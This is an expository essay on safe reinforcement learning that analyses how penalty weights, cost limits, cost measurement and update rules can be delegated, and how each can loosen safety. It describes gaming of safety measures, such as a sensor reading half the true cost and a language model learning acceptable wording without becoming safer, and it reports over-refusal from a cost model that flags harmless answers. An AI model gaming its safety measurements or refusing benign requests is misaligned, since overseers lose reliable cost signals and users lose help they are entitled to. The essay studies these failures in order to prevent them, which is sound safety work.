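# Risks of letting learning systems set their own safety penalties

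## Who controls the penalty: the four settings of safety training

A safety penalty is an amount that a training procedure subtracts from an AI system's score when the system does something unsafe. Engineers use these penalties to keep robots from colliding with things and to limit delays in communication networks. Setting a penalty requires deciding how much to subtract, how much harm to tolerate and how to measure harm. People can make these decisions once and keep them fixed, or they can leave some of them to an automatic procedure, to the system under training, or to a company that earns more when the penalty is weak. How much can go wrong depends on which decisions they hand over.

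### Training with a cost limit

Most research on safety penalties belongs to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. The system, called the agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many rounds, the training procedure adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so that it takes actions with good consequences more often. The goal is to maximize the return, which is the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a drone that provides network coverage from the air. Hovering over a crowd brings the highest immediate reward, but if the battery is low, flying off to recharge may bring a higher return.

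The return contains only what the designer put into the reward. An engineer could subtract 100 points for a collision, but Bista notes that the agent may still collide if it expects to gain more than that elsewhere. Safe reinforcement learning therefore counts unsafe events, such as collisions or rule violations, in a separate tally called the safety cost. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated environments for testing such methods. Its robots cross cluttered ground to reach a goal, press a button or push an object, and the cost rises each time a robot runs into the clutter.

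The usual mathematical frame is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a model in which the next situation and reward depend only on the present situation and the action, and the constrained version adds a cost and a ceiling on it. Write R for the return that a policy earns on average, C for its average total safety cost and d for the cost limit. The problem is to maximise R subject to C ≤ d. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out the common way of solving it, which folds the constraint into the score:

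maximise R − λ(C − d), with λ ≥ 0

The penalty weight λ, or Lagrange multiplier, is the number of reward points the agent loses for each unit of safety cost. At λ = 0, safety costs have no effect on training. If λ is too low, the policy exceeds the safety limit, and if it is too high, the policy becomes so cautious that it achieves little.

The product λd is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent in effect maximises reward minus λ times cost. Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020) note in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* that the limit d plays no part in improving the policy and matters only for adjusting λ. A cost limit in a training program therefore has no effect unless something raises λ when the cost exceeds the limit.

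Even a well-chosen λ gives only limited safety, because C is an average and can hide a rare catastrophe. Bista distinguishes a budget for expected cost from the stricter requirement that the system never enter an unsafe state, and warns that penalty methods may exceed even the budget while λ is still adjusting. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a single weight usually leaves the policy too cautious where there is little danger and still unsafe where there is a lot. The same paper describes the multiplier method as the most widely used in the field, despite its weaknesses.

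### The four settings

How much safety this kind of training provides depends on four settings: the penalty weight, the cost limit, the cost measurement (the sensor, test, judge or log that supplies the cost to the training procedure) and the update rule (the procedure that changes the weight, the limit or the safeguards over time). An outside party, the developer, an automatic rule or the trained system itself can control any of these settings, and different settings can have different controllers.

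Outsiders rarely have reason to set the penalty weight, λ, because a value such as 6 or 0.3 means nothing outside a particular task. A developer can fix it before training starts, as Calian and colleagues did for one of the methods they compared. In their other constrained methods, λ started at zero and an automatic rule then found the value. A system that can edit its own training code or reward could also set the weight.

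The cost limit is much better suited to outside control because it is measured in units that people understand, such as collisions per trip. OpenAI gave the example of a self-driving car that should meet traffic safety standards, and suggested that governments might one day base standards on such measurements. In practice, the developer usually chooses the limit, sometimes with little justification.

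Measurement looks easy in a simulator, where the program records every contact between robot and obstacle. Outside a simulator, someone has to choose a measuring instrument, which may be a camera, a test suite or a second AI model acting as judge. An independent laboratory could run the instrument. The system being trained gains some influence over the measurement whenever it grades its own work or writes the logs that others read.

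Developers nearly always choose the update rule, which has settings of its own. One of the two automatic rules that Spoor and colleagues tested had a ceiling of 100 on the penalty, far above the weights of 0.1 to 10 that they tried by hand. A lower ceiling would have mattered, and so would a different outer objective, the quantity that the update rule maximises when it changes a setting. If that quantity is reward alone, a looser penalty counts as an improvement.

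### A robot that chooses its speed

Suppose a robot chooses a speed x. Its reward is 10x − x², because going faster gets more done up to a point and wastes effort beyond it. Its safety cost is x, and the cost limit is 2. With a penalty weight of λ, the robot maximises 10x − x² − λx, and setting the derivative to zero gives a best speed of (10 − λ)/2. A weight of 6 gives a speed of 2, a reward of 16 and a cost exactly at the limit.

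There is a way to lose this result through each setting.

| Change | Speed | Reward | True cost | Recorded cost against limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 6) | 2 | 16 | 2 | 2 against 2 |
| λ chosen for reward alone | 5 | 25 | 5 | 5 against 2 |
| Limit raised to 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 5 against 5 |
| Sensor reads half the true cost | 4 | 24 | 4 | 2 against 2 |
| Update rule stops at λ = 3 | 3.5 | 22.75 | 3.5 | 3.5 against 2 |

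When the weight is chosen only to maximise reward, it falls to zero, and the robot runs at the speed it would have chosen with no safety training. Raising the limit to 5 makes the same behaviour compliant. With the faulty sensor, every other part works as intended, and the update rule brings the recorded cost down to 2 and keeps it there, but the true cost is 4. In the last row, the weight starts low, rises towards 6 and gets stuck halfway.

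The right-hand column matters most for supervising such a system. If the weight is bad or the rule is stuck, comparing the cost with the limit will reveal the breach. A raised limit passes that comparison, but a history of the settings will show the change if someone has kept one. The faulty sensor produces the same safety record as the safe robot, and the only clue is an unexplained rise in reward from 16 to 24.

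Most of what goes wrong over time is drift or gaming. Drift is a gradual loosening of safety that is neither the aim of any single step nor visible in one. Suppose a review committee raises the robot's limit by a tenth at each meeting. Each increase is small, but after ten meetings the limit is about 5.2 and no longer constrains anything. Gaming means improving the measured safety or the score without improving actual safety. The half-reading sensor is a fault if it simply broke, but it is gaming if the training process favoured the behaviour or the edit that made it read low. Bista similarly warns that when a language model learns from a model of human approval, a developer who evaluates it only with that approval model is using the same proxy that training taught it to exploit.

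The pressure to loosen the limit appears in experiments as well as in the toy numbers. Spoor and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated tasks and found that allowing more cost raised the achievable return nearly everywhere. The exceptions were small stretches in two tasks, which may come from the smoothing of noisy results. The size of the gain varied widely. In a task where a robot circles, return climbed steeply as the allowed cost rose to about 20 and barely moved after that. The speed robot also gains most from loosening when its limit is tight, with 5 more points of reward when the limit goes from 2 to 3 and only 1 more when it goes from 4 to 5.

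### Why developers hand the settings over

To avoid those hazards, people could fix the weight themselves, but they don't know the right number beforehand. The speed robot is an exception because its reward has a known formula, so one line of algebra gives the weight. Real tasks have no such formula. Spoor and colleagues quote an earlier judgement that finding the best weight "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself", and their own search supports it. They tried 25 weights on each of eight tasks, with ten training runs per weight and roughly 23 processor-core hours per run. The best weight differed from task to task and with the cost limit. Even after this search, the weight they selected for the circling robot gave an average cost of about 5 against a limit of 25, and the one for a four-legged runner gave about 506 against a limit of 400.

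The right penalty weight also changes during training, because an inexperienced agent causes more harm than a competent one. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the developer fixes the fine at the start and the pay per trip is high enough, the car can profit from driving recklessly. The developer can instead set an acceptable collision rate and let an algorithm work out the trade-off by raising the fine until the car meets that rate.

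Hand-set limits can also cause problems when they don't suit the task. Researchers normally choose a limit for each task, but *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) tests a uniform limit of 20 across six simulated tasks. On two of them, Push and Button, returns fell to near zero for every method. The standard multiplier method stayed within the limit on both, at 19.8 and 18.5, but its robots got almost nothing done. For their version of Button, Spoor and colleagues recommend limits of 50 and 150.

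A limit can also be impossible to meet. Calian and colleagues imagine a product manager who wants to improve one metric without letting another fall by more than "approximately X%", where X is a guess and may not be achievable. So they tested their methods on tasks where the agent could satisfy the constraint and on tasks where it could not. Under an impossible limit, an automatic rule may keep raising λ without the agent ever meeting the limit, which is a good reason to want some flexibility.

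Still, the case for delegating the weight is much stronger than the case for delegating the limit. An algorithm that adjusts λ works towards a limit that somebody else chose, and a third person can check whether it met that limit. If the algorithm can also change the limit, that check is lost. Calian and colleagues argue for flexible constraints only where violations are undesirable but not catastrophic, such as wasted energy, so it would be a mistake to apply their argument to collisions with people.

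### Firms that set their own rules

Governments have long faced a similar choice with companies. *Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation* (Coglianese and Mendelson, 2010) presents self-regulation and meta-regulation as alternatives to traditional command-and-control regulation, in which the state takes discretion away from firms by threatening sanctions.

Under self-regulation, an industry or firm writes and enforces its own rules. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the version available to commercial AI providers, which relies on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies for enforcement. No one has legal authority over a provider that does not take part.

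Under meta-regulation, a public authority requires firms to regulate themselves and supervises how they do it. *Regulatory Abdication in Practice* (Coglianese, 2020) cites peer-reviewed evidence that meta-regulation can work, and distinguishes it from abdication, where the regulator is passive and weak.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it regulates. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) uses a stricter definition, which also requires that the industry caused this change through its own intent and action.

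Many accusations of capture don't meet that condition. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* reports 249 cases fitting known patterns of capture in 100 articles published around four AI policy events between 2023 and 2025. The count suggests that AI companies work hard to influence the rules. To establish capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, one would also have to show that a policy moved away from the public interest and that the companies' efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

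Intent is also where the comparison between a firm and a training algorithm is weakest. Carpenter and Moss do not count a benefit that reaches an industry through bureaucratic drift, coincidence or mistake as capture. An algorithm needs no motive to loosen a penalty. The speed robot's reward, written in terms of the penalty weight, is 25 − λ²/4, so a procedure that adjusts λ in small steps to raise reward will lower λ at every step until it reaches zero. An investigator would find no memos or lobbying to show intent. The prospect of a fine or a scandal can restrain a company, but an algorithm responds to a sanction only if someone has written it into the objective. The developer who chose that objective may have ordinary motives, however, and can face fines and scandals.

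## Penalties that adjust automatically to a fixed limit

In the mildest form of delegation, people fix the cost limit and how the cost is measured, and an automatic rule adjusts only the penalty weight. The usual rule and its main weakness are both simple enough to work through by hand with the speed robot. The weakness is that the cost can swing above and below the limit while the weight is settling.

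### A price on unsafe events

The rule comes from the penalised score, R − λ(C − d). Training changes the policy to make this quantity as large as possible and changes λ to make it as small as possible. That sounds perverse, but when the cost C is above the limit d, raising λ is what makes the quantity smaller. The slope of the formula with respect to λ is −(C − d), so a step downhill adds a multiple of C − d to the weight. Since λ cannot fall below zero, the rule is:

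λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

The step size η sets how strongly the weight reacts. The weight rises while the agent causes more harm than the limit allows and falls while the agent causes less. It settles at the value that keeps harm at the limit, or at zero if the agent stays within the limit without any penalty.

The speed robot, whose best speed is (10 − λ)/2, runs at 5 when λ = 0, which is 3 over its limit of 2. With η = 1, λ rises to 3, so the speed falls to 3.5 and the excess to 1.5. In the next round, λ rises to 4.5 and the excess falls to 0.75. The excess halves each round, and λ approaches 6, the value derived earlier by algebra.

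The weight λ can rise only when the robot exceeds the limit, so the robot has to cause harm before λ reaches its proper level. With η = 1, the excesses add up to 6 units by the time λ reaches that level. With η = 0.1, they add up to 60, although the final policy is the same.

Large steps cause a different problem. With η = 4, λ jumps from 0 to 12. The formula would then give a negative speed, so the robot stands still. Its cost is now 2 below the limit, so λ drops to 4. From there λ alternates between 8 and 4, and the speed between 1 and 3. The average speed is 2, so the robot meets its limit on average but breaks it every second round.

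### Damping the swings

The speed robot adopts its new best speed at once, but a real policy changes a little with each update, and this delay makes swings more likely. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains the problem in terms of control engineering. Under the standard rule, λ is in effect a running total of past excesses. It keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The penalty is then too strong, and the cost falls well below the limit before λ comes down again.

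Engineers call a controller that responds only to a running total an integral controller. They often add a proportional term, which responds to the present error, and a derivative term, which responds to its rate of change. The combination is a PID controller, and Stooke and colleagues applied it to the penalty weight:

λ = max(0, K_P × present excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost)

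The developer chooses the three K values, which set the strength of each term. With K_P and K_D at zero, the formula reduces to the standard rule. The derivative term counts only increases in cost, so it resists a rise towards the limit without slowing a fall.

A gradual version of the speed robot shows why the proportional term helps. Suppose the speed drifts towards higher penalised reward instead of jumping there. Let e be the excess, α the strength of the integral term and β the strength of the proportional term. The excess then follows the equation

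e″ + (2 + β)e′ + αe = 0

where e′ is the rate of change of the excess and e″ is the rate at which e′ itself changes. The same equation describes a mass on a spring, and β adds friction. With α = 4 and β = 0, the speed swings around the limit before settling. With β = 2, it comes down to the limit without crossing it. The argument depends on gradual change: for the robot that responds instantly, a proportional term would not cure the alternation at η = 4, but a smaller step would.

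On the Safety Gym tasks, Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most environments under the standard rule. Larger steps removed the oscillation, but returns fell because the penalty weight kept jumping between extremes. Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept returns high over a wide range of step sizes. In a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, adding the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

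Developers still have to choose the strengths, which depend on the units of reward. If a developer multiplies every reward by ten, the correct λ also becomes ten times larger, and a controller with unchanged strengths acts as if they had all been divided by ten. Stooke and colleagues dealt with this by continually rescaling the influence of cost to match that of reward.

### Fixed and automatic weights compared

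In a study revised in March 2026, Spoor and colleagues compared automatic rules with the best fixed weights from their search. In four tasks a robot navigates around hazards, and in the other four it runs as fast as it can under a speed constraint. They tested each task at two cost limits. For each of the 16 combinations, they trained ten agents with a selected fixed weight, ten with the standard rule, which they call gradient ascent, and ten with a PID rule. Including the search for fixed weights, the study took 2,480 training runs.

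The table counts results from their averages over the last 5% of training.

| Method | Average cost within the limit | Highest return among methods within the limit | Largest excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 9 of 16 | 2 | 27% |
| Gradient ascent | 12 of 16 | 7 | 11% |
| PID | 9 of 16 | 6 | 175% |

No method was best throughout, and in one combination all three exceeded the limit. The largest failure was in a navigation task called PointGoal1 with a limit of 10, where the PID version averaged a cost of 27.5 and gradient ascent averaged 9.1. The PID version also earned a higher return, 22.3 against 6.6, so a developer who compared only returns would have picked the version that broke the limit.

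This is weak evidence against PID control in general, because Spoor and colleagues tested only one configuration, with no derivative term and the other two strengths set to 0.0001. Stooke and colleagues used proportional strengths of 0.25 and 1 in their main tests. At 0.0001, an excess of 17 adds less than 0.002 to the accumulated part of the weight at each update, so the penalty on PointGoal1 may have risen too slowly. But a developer who copies a common configuration can have the same problem, and Spoor and colleagues describe theirs as the one most used in practice.

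Results also varied between runs. On the circling task with a limit of 25, gradient ascent averaged a cost of 19.9 with a standard deviation of 7.7, so some of the ten agents probably finished above the limit. Spoor and colleagues raise the possibility of training agents against a stricter limit than the one they must meet.

Even so, the results favour automatic adjustment over fixed weights. The fixed weights were chosen through a compute-heavy search and still exceeded the limit in 7 of 16 combinations. Gradient ascent needed no such search and never missed the limit by much.

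Further support comes from *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021), which presents CAP, a method for agents that learn a simulation of their surroundings and plan inside it. A plan that looks safe in the simulation may be unsafe in reality, so CAP adds a safety margin to the predicted cost: a factor κ times the simulation's uncertainty. After each episode, κ rises if the true cost was above the limit and falls if it was below. κ sets a margin for error and differs from the penalty weight λ, but a similar rule adjusts it, and it raises the same question of whether a fixed value would be enough.

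Ma and colleagues first tested this in 100 randomly generated grid worlds. The adaptive version came close to the best possible return and never broke the limit during training. Every fixed value they tried led to violations, and the non-zero ones also gave lower returns. No single value suited every world, because a margin that was too small for one was too large for another.

The pattern held in two harder simulations, a running robot and a racing car that should never skid. Low fixed values of κ gave unsafe behaviour, and the highest, κ = 10, kept the agent from learning the task. With adaptive CAP, the running robot broke its speed limit in fewer than 2 of 100 training episodes, while the racing car broke its limit in about 93 of 200. The car's limit was zero, and an agent learning by trial and error will skid at first.

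### Remedies from 2026

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, borrow another technique from engineering, active disturbance rejection control. Their rule continually estimates the combined effect on the cost of everything except the penalty, including noise and the policy's own learning, and adjusts λ to cancel it. Early in training, it also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to the limit. This avoids a sudden jump in the penalty but allows some excess cost at the start.

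The paper's headline figures are reductions of up to 74% in the rate of violations, 89% in their size and 67% in average cost. Those figures match the best setting in one test, a simulated racing car, where violations fell from 79% of training under PID to 20% under the new rule. In the main comparison, which covers two tasks and four learning algorithms, agents trained with the new rule still broke the limit during 29% to 71% of training. Their violation rates were between about 2 and 30 percentage points lower than under PID. Zhang and colleagues also measured the final policies on a separate swimming task and found violation rates of 12% and 14%, compared with 38% and 28% for PID.

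*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* replaces the single weight with a neural network that outputs a separate weight for each situation, so that the penalty can be heavy beside an obstacle and light in open space. Earlier networks of this kind oscillated even more than single weights. When training raises the weight at one spot, the network tends to raise it at neighbouring safe spots too, and later updates can erase penalties that are still needed.

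The 2026 method steadies the network in two ways. It adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and takes effect immediately, before the weights adjust. It also trains the network to match a calculated target for each situation, whereas earlier methods adjusted the network's parameters directly. Across eight simulated tasks with five runs each, the method had the best overall balance of return and cost among those compared. In a navigation task, the learned weights spread further around obstacles as the robot's speed increased, which makes sense because a faster robot needs more room to brake. The theory requires zero expected violations from every starting point, but the experiments allowed a tolerance of 0.1 to keep the robots from becoming too cautious.

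### The same rule in language models

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) splits this feedback between two models. A reward model scores helpfulness, a cost model scores harm, and the Lagrangian rule adjusts the weight between them.

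The cost model was trained on the judgments of paid annotators, who checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, labelled it harmful or harmless, and ranked pairs of answers by how harmful they were. The model learned to give positive scores to harmful answers and negative scores to harmless ones. Its scores therefore predict what annotators would say, and annotators agreed with one another about safety only 66.5% of the time. The cost model classified 95.6% of test answers correctly in the first round of training and about 85% in the next two, after researchers had added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. It stayed fixed while the language model trained, unlike the learned judges in a later section, which change along with the system they grade.

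Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to score below zero. That was hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they required it only of the average. An answer scoring +9 can then pass if ten others score −1. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) object to average limits because a 99% chance of landing a plane safely may not be enough. Their method shows the agent how much of its safety budget remains and imposes a penalty once the budget is gone. In theory, an infinite penalty makes the limit hold in every run, but in practice they have to use a large finite one.

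Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful answers from a small chat model, Alpaca-7B, fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The drop can't be attributed to the adjusting weight alone, because each round also brought new training data and retrained reward and cost models. A comparison with seven fixed weights isolates its contribution better. Weights of 0.5 and below favoured helpfulness too much, and those of 5 and above favoured harmlessness too much. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the automatic rule, with GPT-4 as the judge.

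*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that handle images as well as text. Its rule adjusts the logarithm of λ, which keeps the weight positive, in steps proportional to λ. For small steps, the change in the weight is proportional to λ², so a weight of 0.1 moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1 in response to the same excess. If the weight has shrunk during a long run of safe answers, it will recover slowly when harmful answers return.

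### When the cost model is wrong

The update rule responds only to the recorded cost. If the speed robot's sensor recorded twice the true cost, the rule would slow the robot to a speed of 1, where it would earn a reward of 9, when it could safely earn 16. According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025), the Safe RLHF cost model makes this kind of error on a large scale.

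Of 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF language model, its own cost model passed 94 as safe, but human experts confirmed that at least 714 were. One answer the cost model flagged told a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. On XSTest, a set of prompts that mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that only sound dangerous, the cost model scored 0.07, compared with 0.89 for human judges on the same answers.

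One reason is that the model reacts to words such as "dangerous" and "unethical" even in a refusal. Another is that its training relies heavily on rankings. When annotators rank two harmless answers, the training raises the score of the slightly less safe one, sometimes above zero. Six answers to one prompt yield 15 comparisons but only 6 labels of harmful or harmless, so the rankings can outweigh the labels.

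These results are hard to reconcile with the 85% accuracy that Dai and colleagues reported. The test material probably explains much of the gap, since Dai and colleagues used data like the training data, while Pandit and colleagues chose many prompts to separate alarming words from harmful content. Pandit and colleagues were also promoting a rival method. Still, their figures show that the old cost model's main fault was false alarms, which push λ up and make a chatbot less useful. Of the 94 answers that the old model passed, experts judged 86 to be safe, about the same proportion as for the new one.

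A score that depends on wording can also miss harm. One Safe RLHF answer called money laundering highly illegal and then described how to do it. A language model trained against such a score could learn to choose acceptable words without becoming safer, which would be gaming in the sense used earlier.

Pandit and colleagues replaced the cost model with a classifier trained directly on labels of safe and unsafe. They also abandoned the automatic weight for a fixed penalty that applies only to the part of the cost above the limit:

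maximise R − λ × max(0, C − d)

This changes the case against fixed weights, because the developer now needs a weight that is large enough rather than exactly right. Under the ordinary penalty, the speed robot needs λ to be exactly 6, and a weight of 8 slows it to 1. Under the new penalty, any weight of 6 or more holds it at a speed of 2, because slowing below the limit would not reduce the penalty further. Pandit and colleagues prove that the excess stays below a chosen tolerance if λ is at least the largest possible reward divided by that tolerance. In their experiments, however, they used a moderate weight chosen by trial, and their limit still applies to the average answer.

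Human judges preferred the new system's answers to Safe RLHF's in about 59% of comparisons on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness. Because the new system changed both the cost model and the penalty, these results don't show whether a fixed penalty works better than an automatic one.

Other successors keep a learned cost model and change how the limit applies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the finished model meets its limit, and it adds a constraint that must hold with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost as the model generates text. In both methods the limit applies to the cost model's score, so even a 99% guarantee of meeting the limit would not cover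 harms that the score misses.

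## Agents that tune their own limits and adjustment rules

In the methods above, people chose the cost limit and how strongly λ reacts to a breach. Some training procedures also learn these settings from the agent's performance. Whether the agent becomes safer then depends mostly on the outer objective, which is the measure the settings are tuned to improve.

### How a procedure learns a setting

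The usual technique is the meta-gradient. The procedure trains the policy briefly with the current setting, tests the updated policy on fresh data against the outer objective, and then moves the setting in the direction that would have improved the test result. It finds that direction by multiplying two slopes:

effect of setting on test = effect of policy on test × effect of setting on policy

The procedure can calculate the second slope because it knows the formula by which training changed the policy.

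Suppose the procedure tunes the speed robot's cost limit, and λ adjusts fast enough to keep the robot exactly at that limit. Raising the limit a little then raises the speed by the same amount. If the outer objective is the reward, 10x − x², its slope at a speed of 2 is 6, so the procedure raises the limit until it reaches 5 and no longer restrains the robot. If the outer objective is the reward minus 8 points per unit of cost, the slope at the same speed is −2, so the procedure lowers the limit to 1.

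If the outer objective subtracts w points per unit of cost, the limit settles at (10 − w)/2, the earlier formula for the robot's speed with w in place of the penalty weight λ. Whoever chooses w therefore sets the final limit, and the developer's initial limit has no lasting effect.

### Tuning how fast the penalty reacts

Calian and colleagues kept the limit fixed and tuned the speed at which λ changes. Their method, MetaL, uses the standard rule for λ but writes its step size η as a constant times eᵃ and learns the value of a.

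Alongside the policy, MetaL trains a second network, the critic, to predict the total penalised reward that will follow each action. The policy learns to choose actions for which the critic predicts a high total, so a poor critic leads to a poor policy. MetaL's outer objective is to reduce the critic's squared prediction error, and it adjusts a to do this.

Calian and colleagues derive the resulting update. Apart from a factor that stays positive when the critic learns in small steps, a changes in proportion to

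δ × c × η × (C − d)

where c is the cost of the step under examination and δ is the outcome minus the critic's prediction. When the agent is over its limit, the direction depends on δ. If the outcome was better than predicted, a larger λ would have brought it closer to the prediction, so a rises. If the outcome was worse, a falls and λ reacts more slowly. A run of disappointing results can therefore slow λ down while the agent is still breaking its limit.

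The experiments used four simulated machines: a cart that swings up a pole, and two-legged, four-legged and humanoid robots that learn to walk. The constraints applied to joint angles and speeds, or to the speed of the pole. Calian and colleagues tested each machine with three cost limits and four difficulty levels, some of them impossible to satisfy, and averaged eight runs with different random seeds. The highest possible return was 1,000. Costs ranged from 0 to 1 and were roughly the share of time steps that violated a constraint. The overshoot is the part of the cost above the limit.

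The most important comparison is with a strict method, which is the same algorithm with an ordinary fixed η. Calian and colleagues ranked the methods by subtracting 1,000 points from the return for each unit of overshoot. The last column below repeats the calculation, subtracting 4,000 points per unit instead.

| Method | Return | Overshoot | Score at 1,000 | Score at 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
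| No penalty | 928 | 0.49 | 433 | −1,052 |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 907 | 0.27 | 641 | −155 |
| Fixed weight of 1 | 684 | 0.17 | 512 | −6 |
| Strict method | 648 | 0.17 | 479 | −31 |
| MetaL | 921 | 0.24 | 678 | −52 |

With a penalty of 1,000 points per unit of overshoot, MetaL clearly wins. It overshoots by 0.07 more than the strict method but earns 273 more points of return, so on these rounded averages the strict method wins once the penalty exceeds about 3,900 points. The more exact overshoots implied by the published scores put that threshold at about 3,700. A fixed weight of 1 overtakes MetaL at about 3,400.

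MetaL still has the best score in the table at any exchange rate between about 26 and 3,400. But the average depends heavily on the humanoid, where both methods overshot by 0.47 and MetaL earned 857 points against 295. On the two-legged walker, the strict method overshot its limit by only 0.004 while MetaL overshot by 0.13, so the strict method scores better there at exchange rates above about 1,300 points.

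Calian and colleagues chose 1,000 to weigh compliance and performance equally, so a robot that constantly breaks its constraint loses about as much as one that fails the task completely. Equal weighting may be reasonable for a walker that moves its joints too fast, but not for a car that hits pedestrians. As mentioned earlier, Calian and colleagues exclude cases like the car by addressing only violations that are undesirable but not catastrophic.

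### When the limit is out of reach

To see how MetaL behaves when it cannot succeed, Calian and colleagues examined the cart and pole at a limit of 0.115, once with a constraint that the agent could satisfy and once with one that it could not. With the satisfiable constraint, a increased while there were many violations, so λ adjusted quickly. Once the cost reached the limit, η fell.

In the impossible case, the step size η instead dropped to zero and λ settled at a fixed value, while the violations continued. Training then maximised return with λ held there. The strict method had a lower overshoot, but its return collapsed. Calian and colleagues count MetaL's behaviour as an advantage and say that by tuning η, "the agent is able to influence the tradeoff" between return and constraint.

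λ levels off in both cases, so a supervisor can't tell from a steady penalty weight whether the agent has met its limit. A shrinking step size can also leave λ too low even when the agent could meet the limit. If the speed robot's η started at 1 and halved each round, λ would stop near 4.3 instead of 6, and the robot would run at about 2.9 permanently. MetaL doesn't halve η on a schedule, but every change in a is proportional to η, so η recovers very slowly once it is close to zero.

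### The choice of outer objective

Calian and colleagues chose the critic's error as the outer objective based on experiments rather than theory. The critic's error alone performed slightly better than a combination of it and the policy's own training loss, and the policy's loss alone performed worst.

The researchers also tried MeSh, a method with more freedom, in which a network rescales the penalty at each step and adds a bonus or deduction to the reward. It did worse than MetaL. Of six versions tried on the cart and pole, the one they called best had the highest return (839) and the highest overshoot (0.40). Two others did better on the researchers' own penalised score, with 536 and 542 against its 439. Each version had a single run, and there may have been other reasons for the choice. Still, a developer who picks versions by return adds another outer loop, one that optimises reward.

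Shao, Varakantham and Cheng (2024), in *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning*, apply meta-gradients to λ directly. Their agents imitate recorded expert behaviour and use the experts' average cost as their limit, so careless experts would produce a loose limit. In addition to the standard rule, an outer step adjusts λ to reduce the average of (A − λc)², where A is how much more reward an action brings than the policy's usual behaviour in the same situation.

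In the tasks tested, c is 1 on an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, so this pulls λ towards the average value of A on unsafe steps. With λ at that value, unsafe actions bring no net gain on average. This target is sensible but does not include the limit, and the results are mixed. Across twelve tasks, violations were lower than under the standard rule alone in five, higher in four and zero under both in three. In a driving task with buttons, the agent exceeded the experts' cost by 13.3 with the outer step and by 1.3 without it.

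### Tuning the limit itself

In *Meta SAC-Lag*, Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues (2024) let the learning procedure adjust the cost limit, because hand-tuning limits makes it hard to use safe reinforcement learning on real robots. Their safety cost estimates the chance of failure, giving less weight to more distant failures. A failure one step ahead has a weight of 0.6, and one five steps ahead has a weight of about 0.08. The limit starts at 1, the highest possible value, so it doesn't restrict the agent at first.

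Honari and colleagues want a limit that "improves the performance of the agent as a whole". That sounds like a recipe for loosening it, but their equations give the outer objective the opposite sign from the policy's. Written for the speed robot, where cost rises one for one with speed, the rule is:

change in limit = −k × (10 − 2x − λ)

The bracket is the slope of the penalised reward, and k sets how quickly the limit changes. If going faster would still increase the reward after the penalty is subtracted, the bracket is positive and the limit falls. If the penalty outweighs the gain, the limit rises. Honari and colleagues explain that without the minus sign, the limit would follow the policy's unsafe behaviour instead of forcing the policy to become safer.

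This does act as a brake, but the limit has no fixed final value. Training changes the robot's speed in proportion to the same bracket, so the limit moves in the opposite direction to the speed, and the limit plus k times the speed stays constant. Starting from rest with a limit of 10, the robot would end with a limit of 2 if k is 4, and of 4 if k is 1.5. If k is 0.5, the limit would end at 7.5, too high to constrain it. Real policies have many parameters and noisy estimates, so the relation would hold only roughly. But Honari and colleagues' rule doesn't specify a tolerable level of harm either.

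They tested the method on five simulated robots and compared it with a version that used hand-tuned fixed limits of 0.4 to 0.6. They also tried a second outer objective, which rewarded high return combined with a low estimated chance of failure. The violation rates below are shares of episodes that ended in a violation.

| Task | Violations, fixed limit | Violations, tuned limit | Violations, second outer objective | Return, fixed limit | Return, tuned limit |
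|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid running | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 956 | 813 |
| Closing a drawer | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2.2 | 63.1 |
| Circling car (Car-Circle2) | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 11.65 | 13.79 |
| Moving a box upright | 0.66 | 0.004 | 0.17 | −6.6 | 7.5 |
| Turning an egg | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 129 | 115 |

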